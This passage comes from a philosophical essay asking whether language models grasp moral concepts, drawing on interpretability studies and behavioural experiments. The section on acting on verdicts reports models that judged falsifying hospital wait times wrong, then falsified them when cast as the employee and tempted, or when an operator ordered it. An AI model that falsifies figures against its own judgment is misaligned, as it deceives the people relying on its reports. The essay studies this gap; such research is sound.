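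A natural reply is to define a seeming functionally, as a state that inclines a thinker toward a judgment and can persist after the thinker rejects that judgment, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. Researchers could look for such a state in a model by giving it a clever argument that some cruel act was fine, then checking whether part of its internal activity still represents the act as wrong after it accepts the argument. Bealer could refuse to call this an intuition, but anyone who does so must accept that an unconscious model also lacks full possession of *polygon*, however well it does geometry, because the requirement isn't specific to morality.

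Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, recommend different standards for different mental states. They think we can understand beliefs and desires in undemanding terms, so our habit of crediting chatbots with them has some justification, though further evidence could defeat it. They urge more caution about consciousness. If they are right, a model might have beliefs about wrongness, and therefore nominal possession of the concept, even if we never found out whether anything seems wrong to it.

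### Do models act on their verdicts?

Externalists think a model could do what it judged wrong, feel no reluctance, and still have the concept of wrongness. Internalists think a moral judgment must carry some motivation, but many allow for weakness of will and don't expect it to determine every choice. A model might satisfy them if its moral judgments had some influence on its choices.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the verdicts and choices of several small open models. In one scenario, Dana records waiting times at a hospital. The average is 38 minutes, but an average below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says which option is right. In another, the prompt addresses the model as Dana, and the model has to choose at once. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should enter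 the true figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

The main results for OLMo-3 come from scenarios that clearly tempted it. In 19 percent of these, it usually took the violating option after judging another option right. The figure was 10 percent when the story contained no temptation, and 58 percent when the model's operator ordered the violation. The 10 percent may be partly because the model could reason before judging but not before acting.

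The difference between 19 and 10 percent was barely distinguishable from chance, so Reblitz-Richardson also used a finer measure. Let a be the probability of the violating option when the model acts and j its probability when the model judges, with a₀ and j₀ the same probabilities in the version without temptation. The gap that temptation adds is

E = (a − j) − (a₀ − j₀).

The table gives E, in percentage points, for five models over a wider set of 586 scenarios. Here the models answered immediately both times. The last column shows the size of a − j when the operator ordered the violation, to check that the method could detect a large gap.

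| Model | Gap added by temptation | Gap under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's chatbot version | 2.8 | 62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.8 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, from the same Llama text predictor | 0.1 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 | 52 |

Only the first two gaps are clearly different from zero. Meta's model and Tulu 3 began as the same text predictor, so one must have the gap and the other not because of their later training. If most of what models learn about morality comes from predicting text, these two probably have much the same moral concepts and differ in what later training taught them to do.

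The gaps are also fairly modest. Even when OLMo-3 was tempted to commit a violation it had judged wrong, it avoided doing so in 62 percent of runs. People show similar gaps, and we don't conclude that they lack moral concepts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which people's real moral decisions differed strongly from their answers about hypothetical cases.

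OLMo-3 may also have been predicting what a worried employee would do instead of deciding what to do itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) could help to separate the two, because it asks a model whether reporting someone is morally acceptable, whether people report, and "Do you report?" If the third answer matches the second whenever the first two conflict, the model is probably predicting what a typical person would do.

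When OLMo-3 and Meta's model reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back toward their own verdicts, which is some evidence that a verdict can influence a choice. But Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which obeying a written rule about approval would harm someone who wasn't present, and the same kind of reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward obeying. We would expect this of someone for whom "wrong" meant only "against the rules", though training to follow instructions could have the same effect.

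Picking a letter from a list of options is a very limited kind of action. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the gap between judgment and conduct widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents and face conflicting goals or social pressure. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents make long plans and revise them when they fail, which seems to involve beliefs and intentions. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts afresh, and a small change in the prompt can change what a model does. They leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. An agent would provide better evidence of motivation if it worked over many steps to avoid something it had judged wrong, even though this hindered its assigned task.

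### Looking inside

Anyone who opened Block's machine would find a lookup table and know at once that the machine didn't understand. Researchers can also inspect the internals of language models, but these are harder to interpret.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some of these findings are signs of three kinds of understanding: connecting different descriptions of the same thing, keeping track of facts about the world, and finding a general principle behind many facts. Their example of the third kind is a model that first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it may suddenly do well on new examples just as its internal complexity falls. It has apparently replaced stored answers with a simpler method, whereas Block's machine relies entirely on stored answers.

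Connecting different descriptions of the same thing is most relevant to having a concept. Inside Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a *feature*, a recurring pattern of internal activity, for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it was unlikely to be a feature for bridges in general. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

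A feature for wrongness would have to pass similar tests. It should respond to wrong acts however a story describes them, and less strongly to acts that are merely illegal, harmful or unpopular. Changing the feature should also change the model's verdicts.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* comes closest to such a test. The researchers studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of short phrases. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve nonmoral norms, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) and etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

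For each model, the researchers picked out ten attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, because copying a head's output from one version of a moral phrase to the other changed the model's verdict. These heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs, such as mocking a child, as for other norms, such as forgetting a tent (a ratio of 1.00). It was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90) when the prompt left out the word "morally". If the heads were specifically moral, their share should have been larger for the moral pairs.

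On 400 scenarios written by other researchers, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent. The heads also mattered for phrases in which nobody does anything right or wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle. So the models seem to use a shared pathway for good-or-bad judgments of every kind.

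The features that had looked moral mostly detected the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" nearly as strongly as to a moral phrase that also ended in "morally", and hardly at all to a moral phrase without the word.

Yet the models could distinguish moral matters from others. Their preferred completion of "is a matter of" matched the human raters' category 81 to 92 percent of the time. This information had a small influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the pattern associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent and had less or no effect on other pairs.

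### What do these findings say about grasp?

Models have no separate mechanism for moral judgment, but on its own this is weak evidence about whether they have moral concepts. A model that grasps a moral concept is about as likely to use a shared pathway as one that doesn't. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people judge theft and bad manners with the same general capacity, and nobody's grasp of "wrong" depends on who is right.

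If a general good-or-bad signal strongly affects a model's verdicts, anything unpleasant in a prompt might push the model toward "wrong". That could be why Gemma-3-4B condemned ordinary conduct more often after reading an unpleasant story, although nobody has traced that error inside the model. A tester could follow up by asking whether it was wrong of someone to lose a raffle or forget their own tent. A model that said yes would be using "wrong" for whatever is bad. Since the 14 models could usually tell the categories apart, most might well say no.

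Internal evidence could also distinguish two models that give the same answers. Suppose both condemn the master who beats his servant for amusement. The first model stops condemning him when researchers suppress its representation of the servant's pain. The second still condemns him after the same change, but stops when they suppress its representation of old writings against slavery. We would have good reason to think the second model was relying on what it had read about such cases, and to trust its other verdicts less.

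But the researchers would first have to establish that a pattern represents pain, and they could check it on only so many descriptions. Kripke's problem applies here too, because a pattern that has responded to pain in every test so far might respond to something else in the next. Beckmann and Queloz report that common methods for finding features can pick up statistical accidents, or patterns that don't hold beyond the data used to find them. In the 14-model study, these methods captured little of what changed inside a model between the two versions of a pair, so the models may contain moral features that the methods missed.

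The results also depend on how a model gives its verdict. When models chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a phrase with a word like "good" or "wrong", the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

A model may also use several methods at once. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT relies on rules of thumb as well as a representation of the board. A model might judge some moral cases by whether anyone consented and others by their resemblance to famous examples, and its answers to familiar questions could come from either method. Looking inside the model would therefore be most useful while it judges a case like the overheard dreams, which resembles few examples.
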